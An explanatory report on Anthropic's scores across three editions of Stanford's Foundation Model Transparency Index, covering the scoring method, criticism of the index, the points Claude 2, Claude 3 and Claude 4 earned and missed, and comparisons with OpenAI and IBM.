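# Anthropic's scores in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023–2025

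## How the index scores a company

The Foundation Model Transparency Index ranks AI companies by how much they disclose about their leading model. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, that learns from broad data and has many uses. A company's score is the number of "yes" answers it receives on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure. Anthropic has appeared in all three editions of the index, published in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

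The index's researchers come from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and its Institute for Human-Centered AI, the MIT Media Lab, and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They started the index because they saw AI companies disclosing less while their products reached more people. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, cited OpenAI's decision to leave the size, hardware, training data and training method of its model GPT-4 out of the technical report. They feared a repeat of social media, where in their view secrecy about content moderation and user data had contributed to serious harm. Scoring companies side by side was meant to put pressure on them by giving their ethics and safety staff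 a concrete list to take to managers, and by showing journalists, customers and lawmakers where each company lagged behind its competitors.

| Edition | Anthropic's model | Anthropic's score | Anthropic's rank | Companies scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | 36 | 6th | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 | 51 | 10th | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | Claude 4 | 46 | 4th | 13 | 41 |

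Anthropic's score rose by 15 points in 2024, but it fell four places in the ranking, partly because five of the nine companies ahead of it were new to the index. Of those nine, Mistral had the score closest to Anthropic's, at 55. In 2025 Anthropic lost five points but climbed to fourth, behind IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the average score for 2025 as 40.69, which appears as 40 in the paper's abstract and 41 on the project's website.

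### From 100 questions to one score

The team calls each question an indicator and sorts the 100 indicators into three groups. In 2023 and 2024, the 32 upstream indicators covered what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and the people who label the data. The 33 model indicators covered the model itself, including its size, capabilities and risks. The 35 downstream indicators covered distribution and use, including the usage policy, the developer's rules on who may use the model and for what. Every indicator counts equally, so a topic's weight depends on how many indicators it has. In those two editions, training data had ten and access to the model had three.

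Most companies offer several models, but the researchers score only each company's flagship model. In 2023 they chose it, looking for the company's most prominent or most capable model. In 2024 they let companies choose their own and advised them to consider the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society.

Two researchers then score each indicator independently, recording a 0 or a 1, the source they relied on and a written justification. In 2023 the team usually rounded up when a disclosure fell halfway between the two scores. The two scorers agreed on 85.2% of decisions in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025, and they settled the rest by discussion. They initially disagreed on about 15 indicators per company in the first two editions and about 11 in the third, so a gap of one or two points, such as the one between Anthropic and the average in 2023, means very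 little.

Each company sees its scores before publication and can contest them. In 2023, companies had two weeks to do so and could cite only material that was public by September 15 of that year. All ten replied. Eight of them, including Anthropic, contested an average of 8.75 scores each, and their totals rose by an average of 1.25 points. The exchange now affects scores much more, because companies can clarify or add to their disclosures during it. In 2025, scores rose by an average of 9.71 points between the first draft and the final version.

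In 2023 and 2024, a developer earned one point on the indicator "capabilities description" for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities" of its model. Suppose a company publishes a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training, tests and risks, and one sentence in it says that the model can summarize documents, translate and write code. Both researchers would enter a 1 and cite that sentence. A competitor that described its model's capabilities in ten detailed pages would also get one point. To earn more, it would have to satisfy the four other capabilities indicators, which cover demonstrations, test results, whether outsiders can reproduce those results, and evaluation by third parties.

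### Where the information comes from

The team has gathered evidence differently in each edition. In 2023, the researchers searched for it themselves, following a fixed protocol and using only information the companies had already made public.

The second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), kept the indicators and standards but used reports from the companies themselves. The researchers asked 19 companies to take part, and 14, including Anthropic, submitted a transparency report with an answer to each indicator. They said they switched because their own search could miss information, a company could state plainly what an outsider had to infer, and searching took a great deal of work.

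The switch also let companies earn points for new disclosures, meaning information they first made public through the index's own process. Companies made new disclosures on 16.6 indicators on average. These added 14.2 points to the average score, equivalent to about two thirds of the 21-point rise since 2023. The public learned more as a result, but the 2023 and 2024 averages aren't fully comparable, because only the 2024 average includes information that companies published when asked.

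Fewer companies cooperated in 2025. Seven of the 23 the team contacted agreed to submit reports, a rate Stanford CRFM put at 30%, down from 74% the year before. The researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic, that they considered too important to leave out. They went back to searching public sources, this time with an AI agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 4. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and it missed material that they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so the researchers checked everything it retrieved. They then sent the drafts to all 13 companies for a response, including the seven that had written their own reports.

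Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the index team scored considerably higher, and they concluded that a score depends a good deal on the company's effort. The comparison can't fully separate effort from openness, since a company with little to hide is probably more willing to fill in a long questionnaire.

### The new indicators of 2025

The 2025 edition also changed the indicators. Of the 100, 55 are new, nine are unchanged, and 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old ones. The indicators still fall into three groups, with 34 upstream, 30 model and 36 downstream.

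Wan and colleagues explained that earlier editions had sometimes given points for useless disclosures, such as, under the capabilities indicator, that a language model is capable of "text generation". To earn that point in 2025, a developer had to list the capabilities it specifically optimized for during post-training, the later stage of development in which a company shapes a model's behavior. Seven of the 13 companies did. The standard for reproducible tests also became stricter. A company now has to publish the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat an evaluation, and only two companies did so for their capability tests. Companies earned 89% of the available points on capabilities in 2024 and 40% in 2025, but the questions and some of the companies were different.

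Some of the changes made points easier to get. The question about sources of training data now covers only the five largest instead of all of them. A developer that rents its computing power and doesn't know how much energy its training run used can now earn the energy point by saying so and naming the provider that has the figure. The team also added subjects that had become important since 2023, such as synthetic training data and protection for whistleblowers. These changes make it hard to tell from the averages alone how much of the fall from 58 to 41 came from companies disclosing less and how much from a harder test.

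### What a point measures

A company earns a point for disclosing information, even if the information reflects badly on it. For example, on the indicator for data workers' wages, a developer that discloses paying them one cent an hour gets the point, while one that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it gets nothing. Bommasani and colleagues, who gave this example, warned readers against treating the index as a measure of how responsible a company is.

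A company can often earn a point by stating that it doesn't do something. Under the 2023 rules, a developer would generally get the point if its documentation explicitly stated, for example, that it had no way for users to give feedback. Such statements were very rare that year but became more common once companies were answering the questions directly. In 2024, OpenAI told the team that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, and that its current commitments did not extend to text from GPT-4. This was the only change in OpenAI's disclosures since 2023, and its score rose by one point. In the same edition, the average score on data labor rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers stated that they used no outside data workers. The other 11 developers averaged 36%.

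Some indicators require a developer to do more than disclose information. To earn the point for evaluating risks before release, a developer must have run the evaluation and published the results. The 2025 point for open weights requires it to release the model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model. A total score therefore mostly reflects what a company has chosen to write down, and to a lesser extent what it has done.

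### Criticism from EleutherAI

Within days of the index's launch, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) published the most detailed critique of it, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, on the blog of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. They argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product, whereas researchers use "transparency" to mean releasing data, models and evaluation procedures so that others can check the work. By their count, access to a model's weights and training data, which they considered the two most fundamental questions, accounted for three points out of 100. GPT-4 earned half the points for "methods" and for "model basics", although in their view OpenAI had revealed nothing of substance about how it built the model.

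Their main example was BLOOMZ, an open model from the research collaboration BigScience. It scored 53, and EleutherAI put the correct figure at 85. According to the critique, the scorers withheld some points by mistake. For instance, they overlooked information in the BLOOMZ paper about who owned the computers. Other missing points were for questions that make little sense for a model anyone can download, such as how many people it affects. The critics were not neutral, since they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had.

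EleutherAI also predicted that companies would game the index. In what it called a "mostly pay-to-win game", a large company could hire people to write a paragraph for each indicator and collect the points without changing anything it does, while small research groups could not afford to compete.

Bommasani and colleagues answered some of these criticisms in correspondence quoted by EleutherAI. They wrote that developers who release their weights earn points on six indicators, and that a developer who doesn't store or sell user data can earn points by disclosing that. The critics replied that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the same six points. They also thought it unreasonable to penalize researchers for not denying things nobody suspected them of. The two sides disagreed less about gaming, which Bommasani and colleagues had already listed as a risk in their own paper.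 There they conceded that their bar for a point was low and advised readers to use the index alongside other measures. They defended the questions about downstream use by arguing that an open developer can be fully transparent by explaining what it does and doesn't monitor.

Later editions support parts of the critique. When developers supplied the information themselves in 2024, BigCode, an open research collaboration, came first with Hugging Face and ServiceNow, scoring 85 points for the coding model StarCoder. The result suggests that the 2023 search had missed some information, though it also shows that a research project could do very well on the original questions. The stricter rule on reproducibility in 2025 and the allowance for rented computing power both address complaints EleutherAI had made, although Wan and colleagues attributed the allowance partly to their conversations with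 companies.

The objection about unsuitable questions hardly applies to Anthropic. The company sells access to a model it hosts, so it has users, terms of service and a usage policy to report on, and it resembles the kind of company the critics thought the questions were written for. The complaint about paperwork is more relevant, because such a company can raise its score considerably by publishing better documents.

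## Claude 2 and Claude 3 on the original indicators, 2023 and 2024

The index team scored Claude 2 in 2023 and Claude 3 in 2024 on the same 100 indicators, and Anthropic's total rose from 36 to 51. In both years, Anthropic disclosed much about what its model could do and how people could use it, but very little about how it had built the model.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports Claude 3's results for the 13 largest topics and the change in each since Claude 2. The table shows these percentages converted into points.

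| Topic | Indicators | Claude 2 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Data workers | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Computing power | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Training methods | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Model basics | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Access to the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Capabilities | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Risks | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Mitigations | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Distribution | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Usage policy | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Feedback | 3 | 1 | 1 |
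| Impact | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten smaller topics | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 36 | 51 |

The smaller topics, such as the model's limitations and the protection of user data, have two or three indicators each.

### Claude 2 in 2023

Anthropic ranked sixth of ten companies with Claude 2, four points behind Google. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the first paper, placed Anthropic in a middle group with Google and Cohere. Four companies scored well above that group and three well below it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also tended to earn and miss points on the same indicators.

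Anthropic scored zero on training data, computing power and impact, which accounted for 24 of the 64 points it missed. It did not disclose the size or sources of Claude 2's training data, the computing power or energy used in training, or how many people and which industries the model affected.

Most of its competitors did badly on the same topics. According to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the ten companies together earned 20% of the points on data and 17% of those on computing power. The three companies that let anyone download their models raised these totals considerably, averaging 53% on the upstream indicators, while the seven with closed models averaged 9%. Anthropic earned at least five of the 32 upstream points, or 16%, for its training methods and data workers, so it disclosed more than the typical closed developer. On impact, no company described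 the affected industries, people or regions, or offered users a way to seek redress for harm.

Anthropic earned 29% of the points on risks, 40% on mitigations (measures to reduce those risks) and 60% on its usage policy. A company that presents itself as focused on safety could still score low on risks because most of those indicators require published tests, and in 2023 no company had published tests of several intentional harms (damage that people could deliberately do with the model). No company had published a test of its mitigations that outsiders could reproduce, or had a third party assess them. Anthropic's usage policy score was above the average of 44%. The two points it missed were almost certainly for explaining enforcement decisions to users and letting them appeal, since it first disclosed both in 2024.

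The 36 points already take account of the scores that Anthropic contested. The business magazine *Fortune* reported the results under the headline "AI's big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs" (Lazzaro, 2023). A photo caption in the article named OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies with low grades, although OpenAI had come third.

### Claude 3 in 2024

Claude 3 earned 51 points: 7 out of 32 on the upstream indicators, 21 out of 33 on the model indicators and 23 out of 35 on the downstream indicators. The company averages were 14.8, 20.3 and 22.9. Anthropic was slightly above average on the model and downstream indicators, so its seven-point gap to the overall average came entirely from the upstream indicators. OpenAI also earned 7 points upstream and Google earned 6, while BigCode and its partners earned all 32.

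Anthropic's best results were on capabilities and usage policy, where it earned every point, and on risks, where it earned six of seven. Only BigCode scored higher on risks. Anthropic was one of only four companies to earn the point for evaluating intentional harm.

Of the 49 indicators that Anthropic failed, four were satisfied by no company, seven by only one company each, and the remaining 38 by at least two. For most of its failures, Anthropic could therefore have looked up an acceptable answer in another company's report.

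### Data, data workers and computing power

Anthropic earned its only point for training data by describing how it curated the data. It did not disclose how much data it used, where the data came from, why it chose those sources or who created the material. It also did not disclose the data's copyright status or licenses, what personal information the data contained, or any steps it took to augment the data or filter out harmful content. Outsiders had no access to the data, and Anthropic described no steps to reduce copyrighted material in it.

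Some of these failures were nearly universal. Only BigCode earned points for disclosing the data's creators, copyright status, licenses and personal information, or for giving outsiders access. Bommasani and colleagues attributed much of the industry's secrecy about data to legal risk, because a company that reveals its data may become liable for copyrighted, private or illegal material in it. This is a plausible reason for not listing sources, but a less convincing one for withholding the data's total size, which eight of the 14 companies disclosed.

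Anthropic earned one point on data workers, for describing the instructions it gave them. It missed the points for disclosing where it used human labor, who employed the workers, which countries they lived in, what they earned, what labor protections they had and which outside firms were involved. Eleven companies earned the point for disclosing where they used human labor, including the three without outside data workers. Far fewer disclosed wages, and Stability AI was the only company that both used outside workers and disclosed their pay. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, disclosed that it employed all its data workers itself, in Germany and under German labor law.

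Anthropic's score on computing power rose from no points for Claude 2 to one for Claude 3, because it named the owner of the hardware it used to train Claude 3. It did not disclose the type of hardware, the amount of computation, the length of training, the energy used, the carbon emissions or any wider environmental effects. Other companies disclosed much more about computing power in the 2024 edition than in 2023, and the average score in this area rose from 17% to 51%. Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitting the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

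Competition may explain some of this reticence. Several developers told the index team that certain disclosures would give rivals an advantage, and the amount of computation used to build a leading model is an obvious candidate. The objection applies less well to disclosing data workers' wages and protections.

### The model and its safeguards

Anthropic did not disclose Claude 3's size, components or architecture (the basic design of the network). Ten companies disclosed their model's size, eleven its components and twelve its architecture. OpenAI was the only other company that disclosed none of the three. Anthropic also did not earn the point for full access to the model. Six of the seven companies that earned it had released their model's weights, and the seventh, Aleph Alpha, gave the weights to some customers.

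Anthropic missed three more points on tests of its mitigations. It earned two points for describing and demonstrating the measures it took to reduce Claude 3's risks, but none for evaluating how well they worked, making such an evaluation reproducible or having a third party carry one out. Readers could therefore learn which dangers Anthropic had tested for and how it had responded, but had little evidence of whether the response was effective. Four companies earned the point for an evaluation, two earned the point for a third-party assessment, and only IBM earned the point for a reproducible evaluation.

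The other five points Anthropic missed in this group were also mostly about evidence. It published no demonstration of Claude 3's limitations, and outsiders could not reproduce its tests of intentional harm or of trustworthiness. It also didn't report how long the model took to respond under specified conditions or how much computing power a response required.

### Users and impact

Anthropic's lowest downstream results were on impact, where it earned one point out of seven. It disclosed that it monitored the use of its model, but not the number of applications built on it, the industries or number of people it affected, or where its users were. It published no usage reports and described no way for people harmed by the model to seek redress. No company earned the points for industries, people affected, geography or usage reports. Only AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Google earned the point for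 redress.

Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that developers often don't know how people use their models, because other companies build products with them and may not pass on the information. This excuse is weaker for Anthropic than for a developer that only releases its model for download. Anthropic had many individual customers and monitored use, so it presumably could have published some figures, at least for its own products.

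Anthropic also missed two points on feedback because it published neither a summary of user feedback nor a summary of government inquiries. It disclosed no method for detecting text written by Claude 3 and no procedure for giving outsiders access to usage data.

Two other failures look easier to fix. Anthropic had no public change log that met the standard and no qualifying policy on deprecation (retiring old model versions). Ten companies earned the point for the change log, and twelve earned the point for the deprecation policy. Both are routine documents for a software company and reveal little that a competitor could exploit.

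### Two near misses

The 2024 transparency reports also include useful information that the graders considered insufficient. For example, Anthropic described the stages of Claude 3's training but not their order. The graders wanted a full account of the process and withheld the point, which every other company except Adept earned. The order is somewhat useful to know, since later training modifies what a model learned earlier, but Anthropic could have supplied it in a sentence.

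The architecture point was also close. Anthropic earned it in 2023 by disclosing Claude 2's architecture, but it did not repeat the disclosure for Claude 3, so the graders gave Claude 3 a 0. An informed reader might well have assumed that the basic design was the same, but Bommasani and colleagues required an explicit statement about the model being assessed, even when a company thought the answer was too obvious to write down. They did this so that anyone could repeat the scoring and get the same result.

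Such a strict rule makes sense in an index that ranks companies, because graders who guessed at missing information would probably be more generous to companies they knew well. It also means Anthropic could lose a point without becoming more secretive in any important way.

### Where the 15 points came from

Anthropic made a net gain of 15 points, including four on risks, more than on any other topic. It gained two each on usage policy and distribution, and four in total on the ten smaller topics. It gained one point each on training data, computing power, access, capabilities and impact, and lost one each on data workers and model basics. Since it lost at least two points that Claude 2 had earned, it must have gained at least 17 new ones.

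New disclosures explain at most four of them. In Anthropic's transparency report, only four answers count as new:

- the instructions it gave to data workers
- the products and services that used the model
- whether it gave users reasons when it enforced its usage policy
- whether users could appeal

All four of Anthropic's new disclosures earned a point, so at least 13 of its gains must have come from material that was already public or from a different judgement by the graders. The 14 companies made 233 new disclosures in total, an average of 16.6 each.

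The gains on risks most likely came from the model card that Anthropic published with Claude 3 in March 2024, because developers normally report safety tests in a model card and none of the four new disclosures concerned risks. At least one of these gains reflects a real change in what companies published, since no company had earned the point for evaluating intentional harm in 2023 and Anthropic earned it for Claude 3. The new points for data curation and the owner of the hardware also concern facts that a model card would usually contain.

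Other gains probably came from older documents that the researchers had missed or found unclear in 2023. In 2024 Anthropic could direct the graders to the relevant passage, and Bommasani and colleagues named three Anthropic employees who took part, including co-founder Jack Clark. Points for policies may well have been gained this way, because a company's terms and rules usually apply to several models. The new point for monitoring use may be an example.

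Changed judgements are the hardest cause to measure. The graders initially disagreed about 15 times per company in both editions, which suggests that some answers were borderline. The new procedure could also lower a company's score, because in 2024 the researchers generally took each company's report at face value and gave no credit for points the company failed to claim. In 2023 they had sometimes found material that satisfied an indicator even though the company didn't think so. This change may be why Anthropic earned fewer points on data workers in 2024 than in 2023, even though it had disclosed something new about them.

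Anthropic ranked tenth partly because it disclosed little new information when the team asked. Without the points for new information, Anthropic would have scored 47 and the average company about 44. Anthropic would also have finished ahead of AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, which all ranked above it but got roughly half of their points from information they first published through the index.

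Anthropic's score rose 15 points, less than the average of 19 for the eight companies that appeared in both editions. AI21 Labs gained 50 points without changing its model, by answering questions it had previously left unanswered.

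## Claude 4 on the revised indicators, December 2025

Claude 4 earned 46 points: 3 out of 34 on the upstream indicators, 17 out of 30 on the model indicators and 26 out of 36 on the downstream indicators. The averages across companies were 9.2, 13.8 and 17.8. Anthropic disclosed much more than average about how it releases its model and governs its use, but much less about how it builds the model.

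The table shows scores in points, converted from the percentages Wan and colleagues published. Scores for the smaller topics are calculated from the companies' totals. OpenAI and IBM are included for comparison.

| Topic | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring data | 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Properties of the data | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Computing power | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
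| Other upstream topics | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Model information | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Access to the model | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Capabilities | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Risks | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Mitigations in the model | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Release | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Usage data | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Impact | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Model behavior policy | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Mitigations in products | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
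| Usage policy | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Accountability | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 35 | 95 |

Anthropic earned its three upstream points for listing the ways it acquires data, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it, and for describing how it tells users that it may train on their chats.

### How Anthropic took part

Anthropic wrote its own transparency report in 2024 but did not submit one in 2025. The index team contacted companies in late April, compiled a report on Claude 4 from public documents in May and June, scored it in July and August, and then sent Anthropic the draft. Wan and colleagues named two companies, Anthropic and DeepSeek, that responded even though they had not written their own reports. They described Anthropic's engagement as extensive, but said it was unclear whether it had put in more or less effort than in 2024.

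Stanford CRFM's finished *Anthropic Transparency Report* therefore contains answers from two sources. Many entries are passages that the researchers or their AI agent found in Anthropic's publications. Others clearly come from the company, such as "We cannot disclose this information" and "We think we should receive this point". One of the company's entries cites a study that Anthropic published in September 2025, months after the team compiled its draft. The entries are not labeled by author, but Wan and colleagues attribute the standard refusal to Anthropic, and the objections are in the first person.

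### Why Anthropic missed 54 points

The answers and the graders' explanations suggest the following breakdown:

| Reason for the missed point | Upstream | Model | Downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic called the information proprietary | 23 | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| Anthropic disclosed something, but not enough | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 |
| Anthropic said it could not disclose the information | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
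| Anthropic cited staff changes and security | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The team found nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 31 | 13 | 10 | 54 |

For just over half of the points it missed, Anthropic answered that the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It gave this answer for the size and languages of its training data, the sources of its licensed and synthetic data, the computation and energy used in training, and the cost of the model. Wan and colleagues counted 27 such answers, probably leaving out a 28th on human-generated data, where Anthropic disclosed that it used internal teams and outside vendors before calling further details proprietary.

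This explanation is more convincing for some facts than others. A competitor could learn something from the amount of computation behind Claude 4, but probably much less from the amount of water used to cool the computers. Google also withheld many of these figures but sometimes gave a specific reason, such as the lack of a standard method for reporting environmental impacts. Anthropic's silence about environmental impact was normal for the industry. According to Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about energy, carbon emissions or water.

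Anthropic may also have lost points by giving the standard answer. A company can earn the point on payments for licensed data by stating that its contracts forbid it to share the details, and the graders noted that Anthropic had not claimed this. The 2025 allowance for developers that rent their computing power covers carbon and water as well as energy. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, so it may have been able to earn all three points this way, unless it already had the figures.

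Anthropic wrote that it could not disclose four facts about its customers:

- the number of monthly users of each of its main products
- the split between consumer and business use
- its five largest business customers
- its five largest government contracts

It gave no reason for any of the four. The rules let a company leave out any government contract whose existence it had to keep secret. Anthropic had publicly announced that it was offering Claude to all three branches of the US government, so it was not hiding that it sought government business.

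Anthropic also declined to publish an organization chart with the size of each team, saying that roles change constantly and that a chart could endanger employees who work on sensitive parts of the model. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer published one.

The team found no information on two indicators: the amount of usage through each distribution channel, and the overlap between Claude 4's training data and the tests used to measure its capabilities. This overlap matters because a model may do well on questions it has already seen. No company disclosed it adequately.

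### Answers that fell short

The 19 partial disclosures are the most informative failures because Anthropic had published something relevant to each. For example, it named outside organizations that tested Claude 4 before release, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, and the US and British government AI institutes. Anthropic earned the point for naming its risk evaluators but missed the one for testing before release, because it did not disclose the terms of the work, such as who controlled publication of the results.

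Other answers lacked a similar detail:

- Anthropic told users that it deletes removed chats from its storage within 30 days, but not how quickly a deletion affects the data used to train its models.
- It ran a program that rewards people for finding flaws in its safeguards, but did not publish the terms.
- It published reports on misuse of Claude, but no policy on when it would make such incidents public.
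- It let users rate answers and send comments, but told the index team that it was "unable to provide a summary of the feedback".

Anthropic could probably have fixed several of these gaps without revealing how it trains Claude. The missing information on training would have been harder to supply. Anthropic mentioned pretraining, human feedback and other methods, but did not list the stages of development or explain the purpose of each. It also did not disclose which capabilities it had optimized for in post-training, although it published many test results.

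### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic objected to the wording or purpose of about a dozen indicators and received the point on four of them. Stanford CRFM published only the final scores, so it is unclear whether the objections changed any of them.

The dispute over "basic model properties" was about how the team grouped its questions. A company earns this single point only if it discloses the model's input and output types, size, components and architecture. Anthropic disclosed the inputs and outputs but considered the size and architecture proprietary. It asked for either the point or separate indicators that would show what it did share. The graders replied that three of the required properties were missing. Anthropic's complaint has some merit, since it had earned three of six points on model basics for Claude 3 in 2024 without disclosing any of those three properties.

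Anthropic also complained that the next indicator, on detailed architecture, "feels duplicative". The first indicator requires only a brief description of the architecture, while the second requires enough detail for an outsider to build the model. But a company that keeps its architecture secret will always miss both points. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the indicator on reproducible tests of mitigations. It said it repeats its risk tests after adding safeguards, so the indicator on reproducible risk tests already covered them. The graders treated the comparison before and after the safeguards as a separate evaluation. No company earned that point, so the dispute did not affect the ranking.

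Anthropic also questioned the relevance of several indicators. To earn the point on specialized access, a company must disclose how many users in academia, industry, nonprofits and government received such access. Anthropic named the two government institutes that had early access to Claude 4, but said it could not give exact statistics for customers and didn't see how the number of them would show whether it was acting responsibly. The graders withheld the point because the numbers were missing, although figures rounded to one significant digit would have been enough. Only Amazon and IBM earned the point. Anthropic also questioned whether naming its sources of licensed data would make its development more responsible, and asked how a list of the top products built on Claude related to AI safety.

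These are reasonable questions about whether a disclosure is worth making, but they don't show that the graders scored Anthropic incorrectly, since the index measures disclosure, not responsibility. Some of the information also matters for reasons other than safety, such as to publishers who may want to know whose work a company has paid for.

Anthropic's strongest objection concerned its risk tests. It said some were public, such as a standard test of social bias. It said it kept others private because they contained dangerous information or because models might train on the published questions, which would make their results meaningless. The graders withheld the point because the standard requires code and prompts for every risk evaluation, with no exception for hazardous material. A company that tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon has good reason not to publish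 the full test. IBM, the only company to earn the point, reported scores on categories such as deception, violence and substance abuse.

The same defense is weaker for tests of ordinary capabilities. Anthropic answered that it used standard benchmarks anyone could find online. The graders pointed out that it had added its own instructions to the prompts on a customer service benchmark and had not published the exact setup. An outsider could therefore run the same benchmark and get a different score without knowing why.

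In two cases, Anthropic earned a point while disputing the need for the disclosure. It argued that it should not have to state that its usage policy is the same in every region, since readers would assume so, and the graders accepted this as the required statement. In the other case, an employee warned that publicizing security incidents could reveal weak points to attackers. Anthropic did not commit to publishing incidents, but earned the point because the graders considered its reporting policy clear enough.

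### Why 51 and 46 are not like for like

Under the revised indicators, some of Anthropic's old disclosures no longer earned points, while other information it had published earned points on new questions. The fall from 51 to 46 therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic disclosed five fewer facts.

Data filtering is the clearest example. In the Claude 4 system card (Anthropic's term for a model card), the company wrote that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", "including deduplication and classification". Nearly the same sentence about Claude 3 had earned Anthropic its only point on training data in 2024. In 2025 the graders gave it a 0. The revised indicator requires a company to disclose all its methods, and the graders said that "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete. They also considered "cleaning" and "filtering" too broad.

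Anthropic also earned a point for Claude 3, but not for Claude 4, by naming Amazon and Google as its computing suppliers. For Claude 4, the evidence was two company announcements about the partnerships, and Anthropic said that how it divided hardware between suppliers was confidential. The graders could not tell which supplier had provided the computing power for Claude Opus 4, the more powerful of the two Claude 4 models. Anthropic is partly responsible for losing the point, because the announcements described its suppliers in general and not the hardware used for this model.

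Anthropic lost the point for instructions to data workers for a similar reason. The graders knew of instructions in Anthropic's earlier research but could not tell whether the company still used them. Anthropic published more about the treatment of these workers but got no point for it. The 2025 edition combines pay, location and labor protections, which were separate indicators in 2024, and the graders found "significant information" about protections but nothing on pay.

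The revision also helped Anthropic. It earned all three points on accountability and four of seven on monitoring after release, two topics that Wan and colleagues describe as completely new. The topics include whistleblower protection, commitments to governments and a process for reporting flaws in the model.

Other points reflect real improvements on subjects that Anthropic had failed in 2024:

- It published statistics on Claude's use by country, which no company had done adequately in 2024.
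- It released data on the kinds of tasks people use Claude for.
- Its change log met the standard, as did its policy on retiring old models.
- It published test results with and without its safeguards. Only IBM and OpenAI also earned this point.

Claude 4 earned the point for methods of detecting text written by the model, which Claude 3 had missed. The graders interpreted a passage on Anthropic's website as an acknowledgement that the company does not watermark text, meaning that it adds no hidden signal to identify Claude's writing. Despite the added point, readers still had no way to detect that writing.

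Because the indicator changes could raise or lower scores, the five-point fall can't be divided neatly between stricter grading and reduced disclosure. The fall was also close to the average of about six points for the nine companies in both editions. A direct comparison would require scoring Claude 4 on the 2024 indicators.

### Comparison with OpenAI and IBM

Anthropic and OpenAI received the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI missed. OpenAI earned two that Anthropic missed, one for publishing the terms of its program for reporting flaws and one for its policy on retaining and deleting data.

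Three of Anthropic's 13 extra points were for usage data. It gained two each on acquiring data, access to the model and usage policy, and one each on four other topics. On access, for example, it disclosed how outside researchers could apply for free use of Claude. OpenAI had written its own report, so writing one did not guarantee a higher score. Wan and colleagues noted that OpenAI disclosed more than Anthropic on some subjects outside the index, such as the effects of its models on users' mental health.

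IBM scored 95 points for its Granite 3.3 model, the highest score in the index's history. It earned 51 of the 54 points that Anthropic missed, while Anthropic earned only two that IBM missed. The upstream indicators account for 31 points of the 49-point gap between the two companies, and IBM earned all 34 of them. IBM gave outside organizations access to its training data and gave researchers enough detail to replicate the data.

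Wan and colleagues concluded from such differences that transparency depends largely on a company's choices. IBM's score does show that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, but IBM may have had less to lose by answering. It releases Granite's weights and sells mainly to businesses, which often want to know what went into a model before they build on it. IBM estimated the total cost of one Granite 3 model at $10 million, and a developer competing to build the most capable model probably has more to lose by revealing its methods. Wan and colleagues also disclosed that Stanford's AI centers have a partnership with IBM, and said it had not affected the results.

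IBM's example is most relevant to indicators that have little to do with trade secrets. Anthropic could publish a summary of user feedback or the terms of its outside safety tests without helping a competitor train a better model.

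## What Anthropic has published outside the index

Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on any of its three scores. Its objections to the 2025 indicators are public only because Stanford CRFM published them in the transparency report. Anthropic publishes a good deal on its own website, mostly about how people use Claude and how the company manages the risks, but there is no evidence that it does so in response to the index.

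### The Transparency Hub

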